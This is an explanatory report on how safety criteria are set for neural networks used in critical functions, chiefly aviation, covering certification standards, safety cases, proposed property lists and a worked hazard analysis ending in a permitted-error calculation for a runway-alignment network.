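# Establishing safety criteria for neural networks before they are used in critical functions

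## Why a neural network needs its own safety criteria

A safety criterion for a neural network is a property that its developers must show it has before anyone relies on it for a given function. One criterion might require that the output stay within fixed limits, another that a small change in the input never produce a large change in the output. Engineers set such criteria where a wrong output could contribute to harm, for instance in a network that brakes a car, advises a pilot or helps steer an aircraft. Conventional software rarely needs its own criteria of this kind, because the people who approve it can trace each written requirement to the code that carries it out. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so they cannot trace requirements to code in this way, and most of what regulators have learned about accepting software no longer applies well.

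### What a trained network is

A feed-forward network is a fixed chain of arithmetic. Numbers enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and come out at an output layer. Each layer consists of nodes. A node multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For inputs a₁ to aₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the node computes

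output = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Without the kink at zero, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could represent only straight-line relations.

Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, draw a small specimen with three inputs, three hidden layers of six nodes each and two outputs. Since every node connects to every node in the layer before, even this toy has 102 weights and 20 biases. Networks that read camera images commonly have millions. (AFE 87 was a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute at Texas A&M University, in which Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the American regulator and others studied how to certify machine learning. Its final report is one of the two documents on which most later work in aviation builds.)

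Developers set a neural network's weights by training it on examples, each pairing an input with the output they want. They feed the inputs through the network, measure the error in its outputs with a loss function, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, many times. They keep some examples out of training and use them to test the result. The term "validation" can cause confusion because machine-learning engineers use "validation set" to mean the data for choosing between candidate networks, whereas safety engineers use "validation" to mean checking that the requirements themselves are right.

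A network might, for example, use camera images of a taxiway to estimate how many metres an aircraft has strayed from the painted centreline. A conventional programmer given a requirement to handle wet paint would write code for it. The network's developers instead collect labelled photographs and train the network on them, without writing a rule about wet paint. Whether the network handles wet paint depends on whether the photographs showed any and on the weights that training produced.

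### How critical software normally wins acceptance

In aviation, analysts start by listing the aircraft's functions. They ask what would happen if each were lost or malfunctioned, and sort the resulting failure conditions by severity. The worst condition a function can contribute to determines its design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously its developers must work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines the severities and permitted likelihoods for large aeroplanes in words. The table below follows the wording in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and its last column gives the figures engineers conventionally attach to those words.

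| DAL | Worst effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable: not expected in the whole life of all aeroplanes of the type | below 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a crew too stretched to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of all aeroplanes of the type | below 10⁻⁷ |
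| C | Major: significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | Remote: several times in the life of a number of aeroplanes of the type | below 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor: slight loss of margin or rise in workload | Probable: once or more in the life of each aeroplane | below 10⁻³, for reference only |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | none |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the strictest figure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, comes from the objective of less than one accident in ten million hours for all systems together. The calculation assumes, as a round number, that a large aircraft has a hundred failure conditions that could each kill, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one event in about 114,000 years of uninterrupted flight. The FAA's fail-safe principle also requires designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however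 unlikely that is, and to ensure that such a failure would not be catastrophic.

The probabilities in the table apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, and assessors calculate them from the failure rates of hardware. DAL A software has no failure rate, so the figure of 10⁻⁹ does not describe it. Redman and colleagues point out that assessors judge software purely qualitatively, and that if a team has followed a development process as rigorous as the assigned level requires, assessors assume that no design error remains that could contribute to the hazard.

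That process follows several related standards. ARP4754 covers the aircraft and its systems, ARP4761 the hazard analysis, DO-178C the software and DO-254 the electronic hardware. Under DO-178C, a team breaks the requirements down until each is detailed enough to code. Reviewers then trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Testers run tests against the requirements and check that the tests have exercised all of the code. This work supports two claims, that the software does what the requirements specify and that it does nothing else.

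### Where this breaks down

Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, and Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, remark that people very often turn to machine learning precisely for problems that are hard to specify. The data then serve as the specification, which leaves nothing to check them against. If the photographs include no wet taxiways, that omission cannot count as a fault, because the photographs define a function that does not cover rain. Someone therefore has to state, independently of the data, what the data should contain. Redman and colleagues conclude that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete, may misrepresent the inputs that will occur, and provides no guarantee about the inputs it leaves out.

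They illustrate the danger with a military classifier that distinguished enemy tanks from friendly ones in tests but failed in the field. The enemy tanks had been photographed under cloud and the friendly ones in sunshine, and the classifier had learned to distinguish the weather. The page they cite for this is titled *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, so the story is better read as a parable than as a real case. The mechanism it describes is real, though, because training rewards any pattern that separates the examples, including patterns that no engineer would have put in a requirement.

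A neural network also lacks a trace from requirement to code. An inspector can print out every weight but cannot tell from the printout which ones deal with wet paint, because many weights contribute to each output and no individual weight has a function that a requirement could specify. Reviewers can therefore no longer work backwards from the implementation to confirm that it contains nothing unintended. Checking that tests have exercised all the code does not help, because a single test case can satisfy that check, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

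Safety assessors also have to treat errors differently in a neural network. The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in requirements or design. When a trained network misjudges a photograph, no part has failed in this sense, and the fault has been present since training ended. Conventional assessors assume that a rigorous process has removed such faults, but a network's developers usually know that some remain, because it gets some of the test examples wrong. Redman and colleagues cite the car-industry researchers Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, who say one must assume that a machine-learning component will periodically fail. An image classifier that is right 999 times in 1,000 would be excellent in most settings, but its error rate is far too high to use in a calculation that aims at 10⁻⁹. The rate is also measured per image,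 while the table's figures are per hour.

The last break comes after training. Developers train a network on powerful computers with research software, but the aircraft runs it on modest certified hardware. To make it fit, they may translate it into another programming language, round its weights to fewer digits or prune it by deleting the nodes and connections that contribute least. According to Redman and colleagues, it is not uncommon to prune more than 90 per cent of a network with little loss of performance. Even if average performance barely drops, the output for a particular input may change a lot, and the network on the aircraft is strictly speaking no longer the one that passed the tests. Redman and colleagues therefore want a separate set of verification data, which engineers run only after the software is installed on its target hardware. In *towards AI-based applications certification*,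 Pagetti (2023) describes research into an implementation process that would preserve the meaning of the trained network exactly.

The industry acknowledged these problems on 30 April 2021, when a joint committee of SAE International, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a Statement of Concerns, numbered AIR6988 in America and ER-022 in Europe. The committee had been working since 2019 and, according to Gabreau and colleagues, had more than 500 engineers. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examines whether existing standards are compatible with the way people develop machine learning, and sets out what a new standard would need. EUROCAE published the same document as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* and describes it as a gap analysis.

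Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported that traditional methods were judged "not adequate" for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues, also referring to the AFE 87 report, wrote more carefully that these methods do not suffice on their own. The AFE 87 team had likewise called the current guidance "necessary but insufficient". The more careful wording is more useful because it makes clear that existing obligations remain. A network still runs as software on hardware, so DO-178C and DO-254 still apply, and the new criteria add to them.

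The standard that should contain these criteria is late. In early 2021, the committee's roadmap scheduled the first issue for 2022. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) records that by August 2025 the committee had published only the Statement of Concerns and a taxonomy. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date. Carmakers have already had a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, since 2024.

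### Frozen networks and networks that go on learning

All this assumes that the weights stay fixed. Whether they do depends on how a project uses machine learning. Redman and colleagues distinguish three uses.

In the mildest case, machine learning is only a design aid. An engineer might use it to tune the feedback settings for a conventional flight controller, then verify that controller by conventional methods. The finished controller contains no neural network, so it needs no special safety criteria.

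Developers finish training a frozen network before certification and then place its structure, weights and biases under configuration control, so that every aircraft carries the same known version. The FAA calls such systems "learned", as opposed to "learning". A frozen feed-forward network is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output. Redman and colleagues doubt that claims of repeatability can be trusted even here, because nobody fully understands the internal states. This seems to confuse repeatability with predictability. Nobody can tell from the weights what output the network will give for a new input, even one that differs from the last by only a few pixels, but it will give that same output whenever the input recurs.

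A network that goes on learning in service changes its weights as it operates, so after the first flight it is no longer the version that the authority approved. Two aircraft of the same type may behave differently, which undermines crew training and standard procedures, and the network may learn something harmful from a run of unusual experiences. Redman and colleagues recommend a slower way to get the same benefit, which is to collect data from the fleet, retrain the network on the ground, verify and certify it again, and only then release the new frozen version. The FAA intends to limit its first approvals to learned systems, which do not change in service, and the joint committee limited the first issue of its standard to offline training. The criteria discussed in the rest of this report therefore apply to frozen networks.

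### Arguing from properties: the safety case

If reviewers cannot trace requirements to code, they need some other reason to believe the network is safe. One could come from the FAA's Overarching Properties initiative, under which an applicant demonstrates three properties by a method of its choice. *Intent* means that the defined behaviour is the behaviour people want. *Correctness* means that the implementation matches the definition under foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the implementation beyond the definition has no unacceptable effect on safety. Redman and colleagues find these properties well suited to machine learning but warn that they are no easier to show for a network than the old objectives. They also report the view of RESSAC, a European research project, that a safety case might be the most effective way to support such an approach.

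A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It applies only to that use, so a case for taxiing in daylight does not cover taxiing at night. Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. One of them, Tim Kelly, later worked with Zeshan Kurd to propose an early list of safety criteria for neural networks.

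In GSN a rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim that is either true or false. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning by which several smaller goals support a larger one. A circle holds a solution, meaning an item of evidence such as a test report or a proof. Rounded boxes state the context in which a claim applies, ovals state assumptions, and a small diamond under a goal admits that nobody has yet supported it. Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. For the taxiway network, part of such a diagram might read as follows:

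- Goal: the centreline network is acceptably safe for guiding the aircraft along taxiways.
  - Context: daylight, dry or wet paint, speeds below 15 knots.
  - Strategy: argue over each way in which a wrong estimate could take the aircraft off the pavement.
    - Goal: the estimate never exceeds the half-width of the taxiway while the aircraft is on it. Solution: a mathematical proof.
    - Goal: the estimate is rarely wrong by more than one metre. Solution: test results on independent photographs.
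    - Goal: the aircraft stops if the camera image freezes. Undeveloped.

The second of those subgoals shows why the notation is useful. Once the claim is in its own box, a reviewer will ask what rate "rarely" means and whether the photographs cover the stated context. But the diagram doesn't measure how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Redman and colleagues, drawing on work by Graydon and Holloway, note that industry still has no accepted method for justifying confidence in such an argument.

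The example also shows the order of the work. The developers first choose which kinds of property the network must have. They derive specific criteria from the hazard, here an aircraft leaving the pavement, by asking which wrong estimates could cause it and how large the errors would have to be. They fix the operating envelope, the conditions and inputs for which the network is meant to work. They then put a number on each criterion and check it by proof if the network is small enough, or otherwise by testing. Where they cannot show that a criterion is met, they add a monitor that checks the network in operation and hands control to a simpler system. Finally, they assemble the safety case and submit it to the authority. In practice, they return to earlier steps when they find problems. If the network performs badly on photographs taken at dusk, for example, they have to either collect more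 of them or remove dusk from the envelope.

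## The lists of required properties that have been proposed

In 2001 Lisboa reviewed the industrial use of safety-related neural networks for the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain. Companies used networks in medicine, process control and defence, but only in advisory roles. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), attributed this restriction to the lack of any convincing safety argument. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (2000), reported advice from colleagues on a safety mailing list to engineers whose customers wanted artificial intelligence in a critical system. The advice was to design it out, to isolate it behind conventional components if the customer refused, and to withdraw from the project if isolation was impossible.

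Kurd and Kelly wanted to qualify neural networks for more than advisory roles. They listed the minimum behaviour that almost any type of network should show, and presented the list as a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation.

### The four goals and the evidence for them

The top goal is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. Kurd and Kelly add that developers must define the type of network and should use a neural network only where conventional software cannot offer the same advantages. They define "acceptably safe" as satisfying the safety criteria. Four other goals support the top goal.

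Correct mapping means that the network computes the desired function, which Kurd and Kelly call the target function, or at least a part of it whose hazards are under control. As evidence, they want analysts to examine the network node by node and weight by weight. Ideally, developers would choose a structure in which each parameter has a meaning that an analyst can describe. Kurd and Kelly consider sensitivity analysis insufficient because varying the inputs and observing the outputs still treats the network as a black box.

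The network's behaviour must also be predictable and repeatable. "Repeatable" here means that a valid output must not become wrong as the network continues to learn. Developers could argue this by deriving limits on behaviour from the hazard analysis and showing that learning cannot take the network's behaviour outside them.

The diagram defines a fault as an input outside the specified input set. To meet the goal of tolerating faulty inputs, the network must either detect and suppress them or keep its outputs and weights in a safe state. Kurd and Kelly mention one solution, a gating network that accepts only data from a validated region. They treat the tolerance goal as optional because some applications can guarantee clean inputs.

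Finally, the network must not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the condition of its inputs. The diagram defines a hazardous output as one "outside a specified set or target function". Suitable evidence includes fixed bounds on the output, a monitor, or a guard network that checks for departures from expected behaviour.

### Testing the list

None of the four goals sets a numerical threshold. Taken literally, the goal on hazardous outputs forbids them entirely. Engineers can meet that goal with a hard limit, because a limit holds every time, but not with tests, which can show at most that hazardous outputs are rarer than some rate. The definition of "acceptably safe" refers back to the goals, so it gives a reviewer no outside measure, such as a permitted accident rate, for deciding how much evidence is enough.

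The mapping goal needs a target function to compare the network with, but Kurd and Kelly reserve networks for problems that conventional software handles badly, and often nobody can write down the function for such problems. Their York colleagues Morgan and Austin had already complained in *Safety critical neural networks* (1995) that neural networks had no "rigid" specification methods, meaning methods that leave no room for misinterpretation. Mathematical rigour does not remove the problem because, as Harper argues, developers can use formal methods to define a system but not to decide which system to define, and these methods cannot prove that the specified behaviour is right.

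How much this matters depends on the task. A surveyor can measure the true distance from the centreline for any taxiway photograph, so developers can check the network's estimates point by point, even though nobody can write a formula that calculates the distance from the pixels. For a network that recognises pedestrians, the only reference is the judgement of the people who labelled the images. Kurd and Kelly allow the function to be partial, which helps with both tasks because developers can leave out the conditions they can't check, but developers still need a reference for the conditions they keep.

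In the diagram, an input is faulty only if it lies outside the specified set, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "fault". If the taxiway camera freezes, it keeps delivering a normal photograph that is now several seconds old. That photograph is inside the specified set, so the goal on faulty inputs does not apply. It also does not apply when the network misreads a good photograph. The goals on mapping and on hazardous outputs cover both cases.

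The definition of a hazardous output doesn't reliably catch dangerous errors, because it can be read in two ways. On the first reading, an output is hazardous only if it falls outside a specified set. Suppose that set contains every estimate up to 12 metres on either side of the centreline. If an aircraft has drifted 6 metres to the left and the network outputs zero, the estimate doesn't count as hazardous, though it could steer the aircraft onto the grass. On the second reading, every departure from the target function is hazardous. Even an error of one centimetre then counts, and the goal repeats the one on correct mapping. A usable criterion has to lie between the two, with a permitted error that depends on the aircraft's actual position.

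The repeatability goal deals with the danger that a network will forget what it has learned, which current aviation projects avoid by freezing the network before it enters service. Kurd and Kelly suggest that developers might allow learning only during development. The goal is still useful when developers retrain a network on data from the fleet, because the new version may fail on photographs that the old one handled well, even if its average score has improved. Developers can check for this by running both versions on the same photographs and examining every case that got worse.

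### A network built to meet the goals

Kurd, Kelly and Austin revised the list four years later in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (2007). The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 still admitted networks only at its lowest integrity level. The paper kept the four goals but now required the input-output functions to be "safely" mapped, where the earlier text had said "correctly". This eases the problem of the missing target function, since an analyst can sometimes show that an output is harmless without knowing the ideal output.

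They also returned to the ordinary meaning of "fault", a deficiency in the system, and sorted faults and failure modes under the goals. Mapping covers wrong weights, missing connections, and outputs that change abruptly when the inputs change smoothly. Under repeatability they added two failures unrelated to accuracy, in which a growing network exceeds its memory or takes too long to respond. They present this sorting as an argument that the criteria are complete. It shows that each goal addresses some failures, but it cannot show that no failure mode is missing.

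Their larger proposal was that if analysts cannot read an ordinary network, developers should build one they can read. In a "hybrid" network, experts write what they know as if-then rules, and an algorithm translates the rules into nodes and weights. Training then refines the rules and may add new ones. Another algorithm converts the trained network back into rules, which safety analysts can search for hazards and correct. Any further learning, even in service, may adjust the rules only within limits the analysts set.

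Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, worked this out for a particular model, which they called a safety-critical artificial neural network. It uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to a degree between 0 and 1. An engine controller might have the rule "if the shaft speed is low and the pilot demands high thrust, set the fuel flow to about 0.8". In a common form of fuzzy system, n rules with outputs c₁ to cₙ, whose conditions hold to degrees m₁ to mₙ, together give

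output = (m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + mₙcₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

If two rules have outputs of 0.4 and 0.8 and their conditions hold to degrees 0.25 and 0.75, the combined output is 0.7. Because this is a weighted average, it always lies between the smallest and largest c. If an engineer keeps every c between 0.2 and 0.9, the output stays in that range for every input that at least one rule covers, even if learning changes the c values within it. If no rule applies, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer, so analysts must also check that every possible input has at least one rule that applies.

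In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005), Kurd and Kelly had already tried the model in a simulation of a jet engine. A simulation can show that the idea is workable, but this falls far short of approval by an authority. They claim that the design permits "certified learning and generalisation" in highly critical roles. The argument is attractive for a controller with a handful of meaningful inputs, but it offers little for camera images, because no expert can state rules about individual pixels. Kurd and Kelly had also warned in 2003 that constraints added to support the safety argument could reduce a network's performance too much.

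Kurd, Kelly and colleagues point out in *Establishing a framework for dynamic risk management in 'intelligent' aero-engine control* that a change in operating context may invalidate the limits that analysts derived beforehand. For example, a fuel limit that is safe for a healthy engine may be wrong for a damaged one. Even after this work, Hessami and Sutherland (2019) wrote in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* that people still considered it impossible to prove systems based on neural networks acceptably safe.

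### Lists from York, the FAA and EASA

Bedford, Morgan and Austin published an older list at York in 1996, as requirements for a future standard on neural networks. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) reproduces it with eighteen entries. Most are tasks that the standard should require of developers, such as stating where the network's high-level goals come from, showing that the training data represent those goals, describing how they measure performance during training, and establishing how the network can fail and with what consequences. Other entries cover staff knowledge and the make-up of the committee that studies the hazards.

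Austin later joined Kurd and Kelly in criticising this list, which was his own, as an example of over-reliance on process, because evidence that a team followed a procedure does little to show how the network behaves. The criticism is fair for the entries on staff and committees, but less so for two others, which call for tests of generalisation and an investigation of the network's behaviour over its whole input space. The second of these goes further than anything Kurd and Kelly ask for. For images, developers could not meet it by testing and would need a mathematical proof, because even for grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible pictures has more than 24,000 digits.

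Alexander and colleagues wrote for a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network. They checked their own objectives against the 1996 list, matching twelve of its eighteen entries and setting the other six aside as questions of staffing, architecture or the wider system. They found nothing in the list on changes to a network after it enters service, which they attributed to the list's age.

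The FAA's list consists of things to measure. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it has described six characteristics of a trained model in technical meetings with industry:

- Precision is how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data.
- Behaviour is what the model does, both for inputs inside the operating envelope (intended behaviour) and for inputs outside it (unintended behaviour).
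- Expected error is a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- Level of confidence is a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is.
- Sensitivity is the change in the output when the input changes.
- Data completeness means that the modelling data cover the domain of valid inputs.

The FAA expects an applicant to write requirements for its own system in these terms and then show that the installed system meets them. Most of the characteristics can be quantified, unlike "correctly mapped", and the FAA leaves the applicant to set the numbers. For example, the taxiway developers could require that a one per cent change in image brightness never move the estimate by more than ten centimetres.

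Precision refers to the data the developers have, while expected error concerns predictions, which in practice means new inputs. A network that has memorised the developers' photographs will score well on precision and badly on expected error. If the applicant measures expected error as an average, it can also hide rare, large errors. One network may be wrong by 0.3 metres on every photograph, and another exact on 99 photographs and wrong by 30 metres on the hundredth. Both have an average error of 0.3 metres, but only the second is likely to send an aircraft off the pavement. The FAA applies "unintended" to inputs outside the envelope, so a gross misreading inside the envelope counts as an error in intended behaviour.

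In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, Pham (2025), the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser on machine learning, argues that a component's requirements come from the system level and do not depend on how its developers chose to build it, and that its verification should not depend on that choice either. He also shows that collecting more data is not enough for completeness, because gathering far more examples from one part of the envelope than from the rest shifts the model towards that part.

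The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. Under the definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote from EASA's 2024 guidance, the resulting network must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise sufficiently and be sufficiently robust. EASA asks for a numerical bound on generalisation. Robustness covers both small disturbances of the input and adverse or abnormal conditions, which are different problems. The output should remain stable when there is noise in a clear photograph, but if mud covers the lens, the system should recognise that it cannot see. Pham treats learning assurance more narrowly, as the responsibility of those who write the training software, and holds the model's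 developers responsible for how it behaves.

### The lists side by side

The table matches properties by meaning because the same word often means different things in different lists. "Missing" means the list does not contain the property, even if its publisher covers it elsewhere.

| Property | Four goals (2003) | York requirements (1996) | FAA characteristics | EASA definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
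| Right outputs inside the operating envelope | Correct mapping | Stated input-output characteristics | Precision, intended behaviour | Performance |
| Good results on new data | Only as part of correct mapping | Generalisation tests | Expected error | Generalisation |
| Small input changes have small effects | Missing | Only through study of the whole input space | Sensitivity | Robustness |
| Safe response outside the envelope | Tolerance of faulty inputs | Only through study of the whole input space | Unintended behaviour | Robustness, in part |
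| No hazardous outputs | No hazardous outputs | Failure modes and consequences | Missing | Missing |
| A measure of trust in the output | Missing | Possible as an additional output | Level of confidence | Missing |
| Data that cover the envelope | Missing | Representative training data | Data completeness | Missing (separate data objectives) |
| Nothing lost through later learning | Predictable and repeatable behaviour | Missing | Missing (first approvals for frozen networks only) | Missing (offline training only) |
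| Same behaviour on the target hardware | Missing | Only as a choice of software method | Missing | Missing (separate objective) |

The largest difference is in the row on hazardous outputs. Neither authority's list mentions hazards, because both expect safety assessors to analyse the system and pass requirements down to the network. This works only if someone turns each hazard into a requirement on the network's output. Otherwise a network can score well on all six FAA characteristics and still produce a hazardous output. Kurd and Kelly include hazards in their list, where a reviewer will notice if nobody has dealt with them.

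In 2017, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed properties for automated driving that fill some of the other gaps. Their safety argument, as Alexander and colleagues summarise it, requires a function to withstand differences between the computer that trained it and the one that runs it, which addresses the last row of the table. It also requires the function to behave uniformly across critical classes of situations. Alexander and colleagues doubt whether every system needs this uniformity, but there is a good case for it when developers report averages, because a pedestrian detector with an excellent overall score may still do badly with children or at dusk.

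All four columns omit two properties that control engineers would expect. One is monotonicity, which would require, for example, that a braking network never brake less because an obstacle is closer. The other is closed-loop stability, which concerns the aircraft and the network together. A small error in each estimate can grow into a widening swing from side to side if every correction overshoots. None of the lists sets different thresholds for different levels of criticality. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this about their own objectives and expect that most would apply at every level, perhaps with more thorough or more independent evidence at the critical levels. Developers who adopt any of these lists must therefore work out how strict each criterion has to be for their system.

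## Deriving criteria from hazards and failure modes

Neither the FAA's list nor EASA's definition mentions hazards, so someone has to work out which errors of a particular network could hurt people. To do this, engineers work down from a function of the whole aircraft, such as steering along the runway, to a requirement on the network's output. Kurd and Kelly named two established techniques that help. In functional failure analysis, analysts go through a system's functions, consider how each could fail and decide what to change in the design. In a software hazard and operability study (SHAZOP), they apply a list of guide words to the system to find hazards nobody has considered yet.

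*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince et al., 2026) takes such an analysis from the aircraft down to a neural network. The system is hypothetical, and the team, from GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, assumed DAL A, the strictest level, to give its method a hard test. The FAA sponsored the research, but it is not FAA policy.

### The runway-alignment system

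After touchdown, the system keeps the aircraft's nose in line with the centre of the runway. The aircraft carries one camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, with an input filter and a trained network. The filter blocks images unlike those in the training data. The network uses each remaining image to estimate the crosstrack position (the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline) and the heading angle between the aircraft and the runway. A flight management system uses the three pairs of estimates to compute a correction and sends it to the autopilot. A human can override the autopilot in only one of the system's two versions.

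The images come from a public Stanford dataset for taxiing research and were generated in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, with a Cessna 208B on a runway at Grant County International Airport. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) had introduced a way to shrink such images so that a very small network could process them. The method crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, reduces the rest to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, and shifts the brightness so that every image has the same average. The network that Paul and colleagues study has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 nodes before its two outputs.

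They compare five versions of it. Four were trained on images of a single condition, and the fifth on all 179,327 training images. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) on separate test images, with both outputs combined into one figure.

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.32 | 4.74 | 2.94 | 103.40 |
| Afternoon | 3.91 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 68.90 |
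| Overcast | 2.62 | 3.88 | 1.17 | 78.47 |
| Night | 69.61 | 71.08 | 58.09 | 21.59 |
| All four | 3.23 | 3.73 | 2.73 | 15.74 |

The network trained on all the images has the lowest error of any network at night, but that error is four to six times its daytime errors. Under cloud, its error is more than twice that of the network trained only on overcast images. The data also don't quite match the task. In the experiments of Julian and colleagues, the aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second, far slower than an aircraft that has just landed, and the dataset contains only views from the right wing.

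### From the aircraft's hazards to the network's failures

In a functional hazard assessment, analysts list each way a function can fail in a worksheet and record the phase of flight, the effect on the aircraft and its occupants, the severity, and the resulting design assurance level. Paul and colleagues consider two kinds of failure for each function, its loss and an undetected malfunction, and then repeat the assessment for the perception subsystems and the network.

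| Level | Failure condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Alignment system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Perception subsystems | Loss of correction data from all three | The flight management system may find no path along the runway |
| Perception subsystems | Hazardously misleading correction from the three combined | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
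| Network | Robustness failure, where the training data lacked common noise, tilt or stretching | The network gives incorrect estimates |
| Network | Input outside the training distribution, for instance after someone recalibrates a sensor | The filter rejects the image and the network gives no estimate |

They rate all six as catastrophic during landing. A stricter input filter lets through fewer images that the network might misread, but it also leaves the aircraft without estimates more often. If both outcomes can kill, developers can't make the system safe just by tightening the filter.

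The team counts any network behaviour that can lead to a higher-level failure condition as a failure, including a wrong estimate for an ordinary image, which the FAA would call an error. The broader definition makes sense in a hazard analysis because the aircraft leaves the pavement either way. The table has no row for wrong estimates on ordinary images, but the team describes its list as incomplete.

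From these failure conditions it writes a chain of requirements:

- System level: the perception subsystem computes the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing.
- High level: the network computes this angle in those phases when it receives a filtered image.
- Low level: the training data include altered copies of images that cover all known, non-adversarial variations able to affect the output in foreseeable conditions.
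- Flight management system: it announces that it cannot determine the lateral position when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The chain shows how a requirement can pass from one level to the next, but a tester could not use it to reject a bad network. No requirement limits the error, so a network that is always wrong by 20 degrees still meets the requirement to compute an angle. The first two requirements also omit the crosstrack position, which determines whether the wheels are on the pavement. The low-level requirement applies to the training data instead of the network's behaviour, and nobody can show that a list of known variations is complete. Paul and colleagues explicitly exclude the quality of that requirement from their scope. The last requirement exists because a single subsystem cannot detect its own wrong estimate for an ordinary image. It helps when the networks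 make different errors, but if all three misread the same marking in the same way, their estimates agree and the flight management system announces nothing.

### Failure modes and guide words

"Malfunction" covers several failures that need different remedies, and guide words separate them. The table below applies six guide words to the crosstrack estimate, where distances to the right of the centreline are positive.

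| Failure mode | What the controller receives | Effect on the aircraft | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output | Nothing, for example because the filter rejects a run of images | Nobody corrects a drift | The system reports the loss within a stated time and another source of steering takes over |
| Too high | A position to the right of the true one | It steers towards the left edge | A limit on positive errors |
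| Too low | A position to the left of the true one | It steers towards the right edge | A limit on negative errors |
| Late | A correct estimate of where the aircraft was half a second ago | It corrects for an old position and may overshoot | A maximum age for every estimate |
| Frozen | The same value again and again while the aircraft moves | It ignores a new drift or keeps turning after it should stop | Numbered images, with a check that the number advances |
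| Plausible but wrong | A steady value within the normal range, based on the wrong painted line | It follows the wrong line smoothly | The error limits hold in conditions likely to cause confusion, and an independent source confirms the position |

Even if a network passes every accuracy test, the controller may still receive a late or frozen value because of the camera or the computer. The requirements for these failures therefore also apply to the components around the network. A plausible but wrong estimate is the hardest failure to deal with, because it passes a simple range check.

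How much an error matters depends on what the system does with it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS, 2021), a step-by-step method for building a safety case, gives the example of a car misreading a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 30 mph has milder consequences than reading it as 70 mph, but an accuracy score counts the two errors equally. AMLAS therefore asks for requirements on the outputs that the safety assessment has linked to hazards, as well as generic performance measures.

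### Putting a number on the error

A hypothetical aircraft lands on a runway 45 metres wide, so each edge is 22.5 metres from the runway's centreline. The aircraft's outer wheel is 5 metres from its own centreline, so the aircraft can move 17.5 metres sideways from the middle of the runway before that wheel reaches the edge.

The network cannot use all of this. Even with perfect estimates, the controller may let the aircraft wander by 4 metres. The network may also misjudge the heading, and the designers assume that this can leave the aircraft pointing 2 degrees off the runway's direction for 3 seconds. At 60 metres per second it then drifts sideways by 60 × 3 × sin 2°, or about 6.3 metres. The remainder is the largest error the crosstrack estimate may have:

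permitted error = 45/2 − 5 − 4 − 6.3 ≈ 7.2 metres

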